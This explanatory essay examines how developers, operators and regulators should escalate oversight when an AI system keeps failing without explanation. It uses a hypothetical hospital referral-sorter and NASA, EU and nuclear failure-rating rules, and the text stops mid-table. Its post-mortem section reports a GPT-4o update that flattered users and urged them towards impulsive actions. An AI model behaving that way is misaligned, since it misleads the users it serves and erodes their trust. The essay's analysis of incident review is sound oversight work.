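# Escalating Oversight of AI Systems After Repeated Unexplained Failures

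## Basic terms and why AI failures are hard to explain

Escalating oversight means watching a system more closely, restricting what it may do, or stopping it, as its failures add up. Spaceflight, nuclear power, medicine, aviation and finance have procedures for this, and some of those procedures cover repeated failures that remain unexplained. Developers, operators and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face such failures too. The invented example of a hospital with a sorting problem shows what they have to decide.

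The hospital uses an AI system to sort referral letters from family doctors. The system is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It labels each letter "urgent" or "routine", and over nine weeks it labels four urgent letters "routine". In week one, a clerk happens to reread the letter and moves it to the right queue the same afternoon. In week three, the letter is about a man who is already on one of the hospital's wards after coming in through the emergency department, so the error does not affect his care. In week four, the letter is about a woman with signs of bowel cancer. She waits five weeks before anyone notices the error, and in that time the tumour spreads. In week nine, while the hospital is looking into her case, a clerk catches the fourth letter. The hospital sends all four letters to the developer, which releases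 a new version of the system every week. The developer runs each letter through the system again, and this time it labels all four "urgent".

A *failure* occurs when a system does not do what its operator meant it to do, whether or not it harms anyone. All four misfilings were failures. The woman's delayed diagnosis was also an *incident*, which is a failure or other event that causes harm, or that a law or policy requires someone to record. The letters that the clerks caught were *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. The misfiled letter about the man on the ward was neither an incident nor a near miss.

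Other fields draw similar lines. NASA (2023), the US space agency, does not count the failure of a test object as a mishap if the testers expected it. Its earlier mishap procedures (NASA, 2000) required staff to investigate a "close call", which was technically not a mishap, and to fix its root cause before it happened again. The vocabulary for AI is less settled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". The choice of term affects how many events are recorded, and at the hospital the count for the nine weeks rises from one to four if failures are recorded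 instead of only harm.

The hospital can have a clerk read every letter that the system labels "routine", even before anyone understands the failure. This is *containment*, a measure that limits the harm a failure can do without removing its cause. *Corrective action* is a change meant to stop the failure from happening again, and it requires knowing the cause. The *proximate cause*, the event that directly produced the failure, is that the model output the word "routine". Nobody at the hospital knows the *root cause*, which is the deepest correctable cause, without which the failure would not have happened. It might be a scanner setting that cuts off the second page, where doctors tend to mention the alarming symptom, or something in the model's training.

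### How investigators trace a cause

NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019) gives a worked example in which a circuit board shuts down into a safe mode during a test. The proximate cause is a current reading above the limit of 5 amperes. The reading was high because a ceramic capacitor had cracked and metal had crept across the crack, reducing the capacitor's insulation resistance. The capacitor had cracked because its ceramic was weak and somebody had touched it up by hand with a soldering iron. The root causes are a fault in the capacitor maker's manufacturing process and the space center's poorly defined instructions for manual touch-up.

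Under the rule at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the questioning stops when another "why" would no longer be meaningful. The example works because an engineer can examine every link, by measuring the resistance, finding the crack and asking who used the soldering iron, and because the evidence is still there. Goddard tells staff to stop work as soon as a failure appears and to record the state of the hardware, the software and the room before troubleshooting. Until then they are to change nothing, not even by unplugging a cable and plugging it back in. Staff who skip this step may end up with a failure that they can neither confirm nor repeat, and NASA has special ratings for such failures.

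### Where the chain breaks off in a learned system

If the hospital had bought a conventional sorting program, someone would have written rules into it, such as "mark the letter urgent if it mentions rectal bleeding and the patient is over 50", and an engineer could look for the rule that caused the error. A language model has no such list of rules. Its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts little by little. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The calculation that led the model to write "routine" is, in a sense, a complete explanation, but it is very long and does not point to anything a person could correct.

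Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to turn those numbers into explanations that people can use. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of their successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. AI agents are systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools, and the paper states that the mechanisms behind their failures in realistic settings "remain largely unknown".

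Understanding how a model succeeds may also not explain why it fails. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, using a simple task. In a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the station, and Tom gave a ticket to", the next word should be "Anna". Researchers can isolate "circuits" for this task, which are small parts of the network that still do the job when average values replace the activity of everything else. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, the circuits mostly gave the right name where the model had given the wrong one, so they left out whatever caused its errors.

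The causes could still be found, however. When the team put some omitted components back into one circuit, the share of errors that it reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement on correct answers stayed almost the same. In several tests on larger models, the gap narrowed once the team compared only answers where the model's choice had been similarly close. But this was a laboratory task with sentences made from templates, and the final test set alone contained 225 errors to study, whereas the hospital has four letters.

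The developer's failure to reproduce the error also proves less than it seems to. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a language model computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that for letters of a certain kind "urgent" has a probability of 98 per cent and "routine" has 2 per cent. Out of 200 such letters, about four will be wrongly labelled "routine". A developer who reruns those four letters once each has a 92 per cent chance of getting "urgent" every time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once, the developer would need about 150 runs. In an agent the differences can compound, because each step depends on the last. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a few tokens separate a command that looks up a customer's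 order from one that passes the complaint to a human.

Developers can switch off the random draw so that the software always picks the most likely token, but the output may still vary. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which affects rounding. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference in rounding can alter which one the software picks. This problem has known engineering solutions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work in which the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from a small open model in all 1,000 runs, though its first version reduced the amount of work the hardware could do by about 61.5 per cent. Repeatable output helps an investigator only if someone has also kept the exact input and the exact model.

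Often nobody has kept the records an investigator would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists them: the inputs and outputs of each component, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the exact version, the random seeds and a log of recent changes. The hospital still has the doctor's letter, but the model received the text produced by scanning it, together with the instructions around that text. When the paper was written, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. Under a 30-day rule, the record of the woman's letter would have been deleted a few days before anyone knew it mattered. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that even a legal minimum of six months may end before anyone recognises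 an attack that somebody planted bit by bit.

There are good privacy reasons to delete such records, especially in a hospital, but protecting privacy can also make failures harder to investigate. Anthropic reports in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its privacy controls kept engineers from looking at the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce bugs.

An *update* is any change to a deployed system's model, instructions, tools or safeguards. With weekly updates, the version that misfiled the woman's letter is five versions old by the time the hospital complains. A developer who reruns the letter on this week's version is not testing the version that failed. Ezell and colleagues point out that reconstructing an incident may require the same version in the same software environment, but there is no counterpart here to Goddard's instruction to touch nothing. *Stochastic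 CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers can put a new version behind an old name without announcing it, so the hospital may not even know that anything has changed.

Some puzzling AI failures are eventually explained, and the causes are sometimes mundane. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and finding and confirming the bug took over a week. All three causes were in the settings, code and instructions around the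 model, which people can read, so an investigator at the hospital should probably check the scanner before the model's weights.

OpenAI was less able to explain a failure that originated in training. In April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. In a statement that Ezell and colleagues quote, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part" in combination.

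Stopping a symptom can hide its cause. Anthropic reported that in December 2024 it found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers believed they had fixed the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug it had been masking. They could not reproduce that bug on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models it might have affected, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

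### Who oversees, and what they can tighten

The developer and the organisation that deploys the system exercise *internal oversight*. *External oversight* comes from a regulator or an independent evaluator who has no part in building or running the system. Insiders have the logs and the model and can act the same day, but Ezell and colleagues observe that they have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Outsiders can compare cases across many hospitals, but they depend on what others tell them, and the public incident databases, which draw on news articles and voluntary reports, lack the records that would show a cause. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. At the hospital, clerks caught two of the four letters.

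Either side can tighten the same five things, here with the hospital as the example.

| Measure | Internal: hospital or developer | External: regulator or evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff log every misfiled letter, harmless ones included | The regulator demands notice of failures as well as of harm |
| Sign-off | A named doctor approves each new version before use | The regulator reviews updates before release |
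| Inspection | The developer reruns old letters, many times each, on every version | An evaluator tests the system and reads its logs |
| Limits on use | The hospital sorts suspected cancer referrals by hand | The regulator confines the system to certain specialties |
| Suspension | The hospital switches the system off | The regulator orders every hospital to stop using it |

An independent evaluator can usually only inspect and recommend. The orders in the right-hand column must come from a regulator with the legal power to give them.

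The right measure for four misfiled letters depends on questions that the hospital, the developer and the regulator may well answer differently. Are the misfilings unexplained, or has the developer not looked hard enough? Are they one failure that recurred three times, or four different failures that look alike? Is four a lot for a system that may have sorted thousands of letters in those nine weeks? If it is enough to act on, can the system keep running with a clerk's second reading during the search for a cause, or must it stop? And since the developer has updated the system eight times since the first misfiling, how much can anyone still learn from the early failures about the version in use today?

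## What makes a failure unexplained

The developer could tell the hospital that it does not know why the system misfiled the four letters, but the new version labels them correctly. Is that enough to close the case? Spacecraft engineers face a similar question whenever a part fails a test and then starts working again. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA's rule was that no flight would launch with an unexplained problem. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) adopted a less strict rule. Its engineers may close a report on a failure they cannot explain, but they first rate the failure on two scales, and if both ratings are bad enough, a manager has to sign to accept the remaining risk.

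### JPL's two ratings

JPL describes the method in NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*. The first rating is for the effect the failure would have had in flight. A rating of 1 means a negligible effect, such as slightly worse data. A rating of 2 means a significant effect, such as an appreciable loss of function, a shorter working life or a serious safety problem. A rating of 3 means major damage to the mission or a safety catastrophe.

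Raters ignore redundancy, so if a probe carries a spare radio, they rate the failure of the main radio as if the spare were not there. JPL gives no reason for this, but a sensible one is that the spare may have the same unknown fault. At the hospital, the clerks are the backup. If the patient in the week-one letter was as ill as the woman with bowel cancer, both letters would get the same effect rating, even though a clerk happened to reread one of them in time.

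The second rating covers the cause and the correction together:

1. The engineers have established the cause with confidence, by analysis or by test, and they have made an effective correction and verified it.
2. They have not established the cause with confidence, but they consider the correction effective in preventing the symptom they observed.
3. They understand the cause, but they have doubts about the correction, because time, resources or test equipment ran short or because it treats only the symptom.
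4. They have not established the cause with confidence, and they are unsure that the correction will work.

JPL regards the remaining risk as minimal for ratings 1 and 2. For ratings 3 and 4, it accepts that some risk remains, and if the effect is also rated 2 or 3, the report becomes a "red flag".

| | 1: cause known, correction certain | 2: cause unknown, correction certain | 3: cause known, correction uncertain | 4: cause unknown, correction uncertain |
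|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect 1: negligible** | no flag | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| **Effect 2: significant** | no flag | no flag | **red flag** | **red flag** |
| **Effect 3: major** | no flag | no flag | **red flag** | **red flag** |

For each red flag, staff write a statement that covers the symptom, cause, effect, correction and possible impact on the mission, and gives the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The project manager signs it, and so does the contractor's manager if there is a contractor. The failure then comes up at later formal reviews and in the monthly management reports. Managers must also review all the red flags together, presumably because risks that are tolerable individually may not be tolerable combined. If a report is still unrated after being open for 60 days, someone must review and rate it. Fewer than 5 per cent of reports end up in the group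 that managers see.

The flag depends on doubt about whether the correction will work, so an unknown cause is not enough to raise it. Suppose a motor controller keeps resetting itself, nobody can find out why, and JPL replaces it with a controller of a completely different design. The cause will never be known, but the old controller cannot reset again, so the report gets a 2 and no flag. Now suppose engineers know that a solder joint cracks in the cold but have no time to redo it, so they add a small heater and hope that is enough. Because they aren't sure the heater will work, the report gets a 3, and also a flag if the effect is serious, even though they know the cause.

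This makes sense if the aim is to find the risks that remain at launch. But a correction that only suppresses the symptom gets a 3 when the engineers know the underlying cause and can get a 2 when they do not, so a team that has learned less may get the better rating.

### Goddard's wider flag

Goddard Space Flight Center used the same grid in the 1990s, and its procedures show the problem more clearly. In NASA's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996), the definition of rating 2 allows "some possibility" that the failure may recur, but a report with that rating gets no flag. A few pages later, the instructions for filling in the form define the same rating as "no possibility of recurrence". Engineers who had each read only one of the two pages could reasonably disagree about what they were certifying.

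In its 2019 guideline, NASA Goddard Space Flight Center defines the red flag without reference to how well the correction seems to work. A report gets one in any of these cases:

- The investigators cannot determine the root cause, or cannot correct it.
- There is no traceable evidence of the failure beyond the first observation (an "unverified failure").
- They cannot reproduce the failure with the resources the project has (a "cannot duplicate").

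The three cases overlap, and often all of them apply to the same situation. Severity matters earlier in the process, because staff open this kind of report only when a problem may pose a significant risk to some aspect of the mission. A board that ends with a red flag must report why the flag applies, what it tried, which explanations are still candidates, and whether a risk remains that the project should track. It must also state plainly that it could not fulfil its charter.

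Under JPL's rule, if the developer is sure that the new version corrects the error, the hospital's four letters get a 2 and nobody senior has to look at them. Under Goddard's guideline, they get a red flag however sure the developer is, because it has found no root cause and cannot reproduce the error. Goddard's guideline seems better suited to AI. Replacing a motor controller with a different design gives engineers good reason to trust the correction, but a developer that has only released another version of a language model, and seen the right label once for each letter, has very little reason to trust it.

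### Failures that come and go

Conventional software also has failures that disappear when somebody tries to repeat them. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) sorts the bugs from 18 JPL missions into two main types. *Bohrbugs* are easy to isolate because the same steps lead to the same failure, and testers can find and remove them before launch. *Mandelbugs* appear to behave chaotically. They may depend, for example, on the exact timing of two events or on what has built up in the computer's memory since it last restarted. A later case study of released software found that Mandelbugs made up roughly 20 to 40 per cent of bugs, a share comparable to that on the space missions.

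A Mandelbug needs an unusual combination of conditions to cause a failure, so retrying may work, and Grottke and colleagues point out that engineers may not have to correct the bug at all. Retrying is fine for a radio message that the spacecraft can send twice, but it is less helpful if the first attempt has already put a cancer patient in the wrong queue and nobody knows to try again.

The ordinary software around AI models has Mandelbugs too. One bug that Anthropic described in 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. In 2026 the company had trouble reproducing a bug in Claude Code, partly because an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff were testing.

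A Mandelbug becomes repeatable once somebody finds the hidden condition, but a model that draws tokens at random and gets the wrong label 2 per cent of the time may have no hidden condition left to find. Investigators can still reproduce the error rate if they run enough letters through the model.

### What AI developers found in their own failures

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several post-mortems of failures. Some give a root cause, while others give only the proximate cause or describe a fix that worked even though nobody had established why.

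OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o belongs with the latter. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update was clearly the proximate cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) offers an "early assessment" of the root cause. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not report testing it, for example by retraining the model without the thumbs ratings.

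On JPL's scale, the restored version would get a 2, because returning to a model that did not have the problem is about as certain as a correction can be. The next update that uses thumbs ratings would be closer to a 4. OpenAI planned to test for flattery before future releases, which should catch a recurrence, but it had not established which change to leave out.

Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem explains its three bugs in very different depth. The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic found the root cause, and it accounts for details that had been confusing. Complaints surged at the end of August because a routine change to how the company spread its traffic had increased the misrouted share, from 0.8 per cent of requests at first to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Some users suffered much more than others because their follow-up messages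 tended to go to the same wrong server.

In the second, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Anthropic attributes this to a "misconfiguration" of certain servers, in which an optimisation for speed gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Undoing the change ended the problem. The public account therefore includes an immediate cause and a fix that worked, but Anthropic does not say which setting was wrong or why the optimisation failed.

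The third was the bug that an earlier workaround had masked. Engineers traced it to the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the hardware, and wrote a short piece of code that triggered it. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. This established a root cause for Claude Haiku 3.5, the model where they had confirmed the bug. For Opus 3 they had only user complaints consistent with the bug, and they acted on Sonnet 4 only as a precaution.

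Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had been complaining that it was getting worse since around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated. They moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same setup as its customers, removed more than 60 optional features from the code to narrow the search, and assigned a group of engineers to spend a week thinking up possible causes and testing them one at a time. They found that older hardware performed slightly worse, that long conversations lost accuracy each time the system summarised them, and that a bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. But they found no large cause that would explain a steady decline, so the failure users had reported remained unexplained.

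An outside developer who goes by johnzfitch then found a problem that the team had missed. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer's account, traces slow performance to a security routine that OpenAI had added at the end of September. The routine deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Programs that Codex started then fell back on slower libraries without showing an error, and the routine left little trace because it ran before most of the logging began. In the developer's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. The developer reported this on 8 January 2026 with code that reproduced it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI engineers acknowledge in the note to the fix that the deletion could cause "significant performance issues".

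This bug can't explain all the complaints. The first affected release came out on 1 October, about two weeks after the complaints started, and the bug slowed Codex down only for people whose libraries were in particular places. Still, it had been in the product for a month when the team published its findings, and it stayed there for more than two months afterwards.

Anthropic's 2026 account of Claude Code gives root causes and goes further in testing them. Engineers removed lines from the model's instructions and measured the effect of each to find out whether the instruction to be brief had done any harm. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for two different models, and the company withdrew the instruction. Anthropic could also state that the bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning affected sessions that users had left idle for over an hour. The company believes the same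 bug explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too soon, because the deletions forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have reused.

The best-explained failure to come from training occurred in OpenAI's models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Investigators then compared answers to the same tasks with and without these creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the training signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

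That didn't explain the goblins in answers where nobody had chosen the personality. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the personality during training and found that mentions of goblins increased in nearly the same proportion in both, so the habit had probably spread from the first kind to the second. Some of the model's answers had also gone into later training data, which reinforced the habit.

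OpenAI removed the signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality. In Codex, OpenAI instructed the model not to mention them. JPL would rate this fix a 3, meaning the cause is known and the correction treats the symptom, and would not flag it because the effect is negligible. OpenAI had strong evidence for the cause, but it did not report whether a model trained with the corrections still mentioned goblins, so there was no evidence yet that changing the training had worked.

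### A working standard

If an output counted as unexplained whenever nobody could read the reasons for it from the model's weights, all of a language model's outputs might qualify, including the correct ones. The category would then be useless for deciding which failures need attention.

But investigators in other fields do not explain every detail of a failure either. The engineers in Goddard's example stopped at a faulty manufacturing process and vague soldering instructions. They needed an explanation they could use to decide what to change, and did not need to know why the ceramic gave way at one grain and not at the next. Finding Anthropic's routing error did not require interpreting any weights, and OpenAI explained a habit that was in the weights by looking at training signals and counting words.

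The objection does have force for single outputs. OpenAI can explain why goblins became common, but probably not why one appeared in a particular answer. With a random draw, there may be nothing more to explain. A workable standard therefore has to apply to the conditions under which a failure becomes more or less frequent. It also has to rule out the opposite error of explaining every failure by saying that language models make mistakes. That explanation fits all four letters at the hospital, but it doesn't help predict which letter will be the fifth.

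A reasonable standard would be to call a failure explained if the account of its cause predicts when the failure recurs and a test confirms that the correction prevents it.

Suppose the hospital suspects the scanner setting that cuts off the second page. If that is the cause, the system should misfile urgent letters often when the alarming symptom is on page two, and rarely when it is on page one. The hospital can test this on old letters that it didn't use to form the suspicion. It scans each letter with the old setting and the new one, and has the developer run the system many times on both scans. If the errors occur mainly when the symptom is on the missing page, disappear with the new setting and return when someone restores the old one, the hospital has explained the failure without anyone looking inside the model. If the system misfiles complete letters just as often, the scanner setting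 is not the cause.

Developers are most likely to skimp on repeating the test many times. NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval* describes JPL's requirement that a corrected item pass the test it failed before anyone closes the report. One pass is good evidence of a successful repair when the fault was a cracked capacitor on a circuit board, but almost no evidence when the error occurs in 2 per cent of runs. If that error persisted at the same rate, 150 runs would probably reveal it. But 150 clean runs would still leave room for doubt, because a correction that only halved the rate would produce them 22 per cent of the time.

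The standard requires both halves. Without the second, an account that identifies only a coincidence might pass. For example, errors could cluster on Mondays because the longest letters arrive then, so moving the work to Tuesday would change nothing. Without the first, OpenAI's restoration of the old GPT-4o would count as an explanation, even though it was only a very effective correction.

The working standard is stricter than JPL's scheme in one respect, because it still counts a failure as unexplained when its report has a rating of 2, which raises no flag at JPL. That seems right, because understanding a failure is separate from accepting the remaining risk, and a record that merges the two loses information that someone may need when the symptom returns. A very rare failure may never be explained because nobody can run enough tests. The honest course is then to record it as unexplained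 and have somebody accept the risk.

Meeting the standard does not guarantee that the explanation is complete. When Anthropic's engineers removed their old workaround, they had code that reproduced the dropped tokens and a correction for the cause they had found, but the workaround had been hiding another bug. Goddard advises its investigators to look for evidence against their favourite explanation, since the true one should fit all the data, and warns that their first theories have a fair chance of being wrong. So a verdict of "explained" should be provisional, and the case should be reopened if the failure recurs after the correction.

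### Shallow labels and independent review

An unexplained failure is a nuisance to the people responsible for it. At JPL, it can require a written justification, a signature and awkward discussions at successive reviews, often as a launch date approaches. People can avoid all of this by giving the failure a label such as "operator error".

JPL's own scheme gives a contractor who wants to avoid a red flag a reason to blame the technician. Failures caused by an operator get an effect rating of 1, as do test equipment failures and workmanship faults found at the first test. A failure with that rating can't get a red flag, whatever its cause rating. The scheme offers some protection, because the team must correct the underlying cause, certify the item as fit for flight and successfully repeat the failed test.

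If the investigators of Goddard's cracked capacitor had stopped at "operator error" and blamed the technician who did the soldering, the poor instructions would have stayed in place for the next technician.

"Misconfiguration" has the same weakness. Every wrong setting is a misconfiguration, so the word does not identify the setting, how it caused the failure or why nobody caught it before release. "User error" is an even riskier explanation with AI, because developers can easily find something unusual in how a customer uses a product. The Codex team noted that people's setups had become more complex, with more external tools attached, and recommended simpler ones, advice its tests supported. But the bug that came to light in January also affected people with unusual setups, though of a different kind, and in their case the fault was in Codex.

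A label can also make a failure seem normal. Some spaceflight organisations call an anomaly "in family" if it resembles behaviour they have seen before. Leveson and Katz (2004), in *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, object that some definitions allow this label for any odd behaviour that somebody has accepted or waived, even if it doesn't meet the requirements and nobody has determined its root cause. The equivalent at the hospital would be "within the expected error rate". If the developer has promised 98 per cent accuracy, four bad letters out of thousands look like a good result, but if all four have the same missing page, they could share a cause that still needs to be found.

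JPL's remedy is to have other people review the reports. Systems engineers review every report that involves an unknown cause, a design fault or a red flag. Reliability engineers then review all the reports to check that the ratings are consistent and to look for problems that recur in different places. They can send a report back, and project managers see the red-flag reports last. On one mission, this review changed the risk ratings of 25 per cent of the contractors' reports. A quarter of the re-rated reports, or about 6 per cent of the total, were significant or red-flag cases.

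The figures come from a document that recommends the practice. They cover a single unnamed mission, and NASA does not say how many ratings went up and how many went down. Still, the figures suggest that the people closest to a failure often rate it differently from colleagues with less at stake.

The reviewers at JPL were also colleagues in the same project. Goddard is stricter and wants at least one person on every board who has no bias towards the design or the outcome. For prominent cases, it wants someone truly independent, usually the chair. Members who disagree with the chair can have their objections considered for inclusion in the report.

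The companies wrote the AI post-mortems about their own products. Codex is the exception, since its code was public and an outsider could search it, reproduce the fault and propose a correction. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for the goblins, because it required the training signals, the training data and the company's records of what its models had written. An independent reviewer of a failure caused by training would need access to all three, or at least the authority to request a test that the developer has not run.

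## When separate failures count as the same failure

To say that a failure has recurred, the hospital needs a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same kind. The most natural and useful rule is to group failures that share a root cause, because one corrective action should then stop all of them. But the hospital can't apply this rule when the root cause is unknown.

NASA had this difficulty with STEREO, a mission to study the sun that it launched in 2006. In *Some not-so-intuitive lessons from key on-orbit failures and anomalies since 2005*, Leitner, a chief engineer at Goddard, describes how three of the mission's motion sensors, all of the same type, failed. Engineers blamed the first failure, in April 2007, on contamination that had shorted a connector. In January 2014 a second sensor lost one of its gyroscopes. A third failed that October, and the little data that reached the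 ground suggested only that the problem "may have been similar" to the first. Soon afterwards NASA lost the spacecraft. Counting by component gives three failures of the same kind, while counting by cause gives one repeat or none, depending on whether the first and third failures had the same cause. Leitner observes that components with a history of trouble tend to keep having it, which is a good reason to count by component while the cause is in doubt.

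### The same "apparent" root cause

The European Union has tried to keep the root-cause rule and make it usable earlier. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). Incidents that are too small to report individually count as one major incident if they meet all of these conditions:

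1. They have occurred at least twice within six months.
2. They have the same apparent root cause.
3. Collectively, they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for such incidents every month, although the smallest firms and some others are exempt. An incident is normally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds. One threshold is affecting more than 10 per cent of the clients who use a service, and another is taking a critical service down for more than two hours.

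Suppose a bank's payment app fails for 70 minutes in March, affecting 6 per cent of its clients, and for 80 minutes in June, affecting a different 7 per cent. Neither outage crosses either threshold. If both have the same apparent root cause and the bank adds up the figures, they count as one major incident, with 13 per cent of clients affected and two and a half hours of downtime. Under a separate EU regulation, *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), the bank reports the two outages in aggregated form. The EU's general cybersecurity rules use the same three-part structure in *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024).

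The word "apparent" lets a bank group incidents before it has finished investigating them. This helps a great deal when the bank can see within hours that the same database ran out of space twice but needs months to find out why, and less when there is no visible cause. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover two incidents with no visible cause, because they have no apparent cause to share. Read more loosely, it covers two outages that look alike, because they apparently have the same cause even if nobody can name it. The preamble gives some support to the looser reading, because it refers to a "similar" apparent root cause where the article requires the "same" one. But a preamble can only help to interpret an article and cannot override it.

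The bank also chooses how to describe the cause. Two outages match if it labels both "misconfiguration", but probably not if it labels one "time limit set too low" and the other "memory limit set too low". A vague label makes it easier to close the report on a single failure, but under this rule more incidents would count as recurring, so a bank that wants to avoid reporting has a reason to be specific.

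The third condition would be a problem for the hospital even if the cause were obvious. Harmless failures add little or nothing to a total of affected clients or lost hours, so a bank could have the same harmless fault every week and never have a recurring incident to report, even if the fault would be disastrous on a busier day.

### Rules that rely on other features

The Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires US nuclear power plants to monitor whether equipment that matters for safety can do its job. If a valve fails to close, that is a functional failure, whatever the cause. But under NUMARC 93-01, the industry's guidance on the rule, a failure is repetitive only if the function is lost again through the same maintenance-related cause. If the valve sticks once because of a badly fitted spring and once because of a loose screw, the plant has two functional failures and no repetitive one.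 The plant can still count both against its reliability target for the valve, and it can count unexplained failures the same way.

Article 88 of EU Regulation 2017/745 requires medical device manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable risks for patients or others. Manufacturers measure the increase against the frequency or severity they had forecast for that device or group of devices. Incidents too minor to report individually still count, and no one needs to know their cause. The manufacturer must also set out its method and observation period beforehand in its monitoring plan, which makes it harder to regroup the incidents once they look bad. But the manufacturer writes the plan, and it can choose categories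 so narrow that no increase in any of them is ever significant.

A repeated event can receive a higher rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which countries use to tell the public how serious an event was, from 0 to 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES: The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains how to rate events at working reactors that weaken a plant's protection against accidents. Raters first work out a basic rating and then consider "additional factors", which together can raise it by only one level, and never above level 3. One of these factors is a poor safety culture, and a repeated event can be a sign of it, but only if there is evidence that the operator did not take enough care to learn from the first event or to correct what had gone wrong.

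An operator that investigated thoroughly and found nothing would therefore have a good argument against a higher rating. That is fair to the operator, but an event that recurs despite a thorough investigation may well be more worrying than one that recurs because nobody investigated it.

Another of the additional factors, common cause failure, is closer to the hospital's problem. It occurs when a single event or cause stops several components from working. The IAEA considers a component's failure more severe than a random failure if it reveals a weakness that similar components may share. Raters can apply this factor to the first failure. Hospitals using the same version of a language model have exact copies of it, so a single misfiling at one could justify checking the others.

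INES is a poor tool for finding patterns, however. The IAEA advises against using it to compare the safety of different plants or to choose which events to learn from, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2021).

Lawmakers can also combine several criteria. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) quote a definition in the EU's AI Act that covers infringements by the same operator, at the same time, in at least three member states. They must also have common features, such as the same unlawful practice or harm to the same interest. A regulator could apply that definition without knowing why the AI system behaved as it did.

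### Six failures and five counts

Suppose the referral system also failed in two other ways during the nine weeks. In week six it labelled a routine letter "urgent", and in week eight it gave a letter no label. The hospital has kept its scans and found that three are missing the second page, but nobody has yet tested whether this caused the failures.

| Week | Failure | Effect | Letter arrived | Apparent cause |
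|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent letter labelled "routine" | None: a clerk caught it | On paper | Second page missing |
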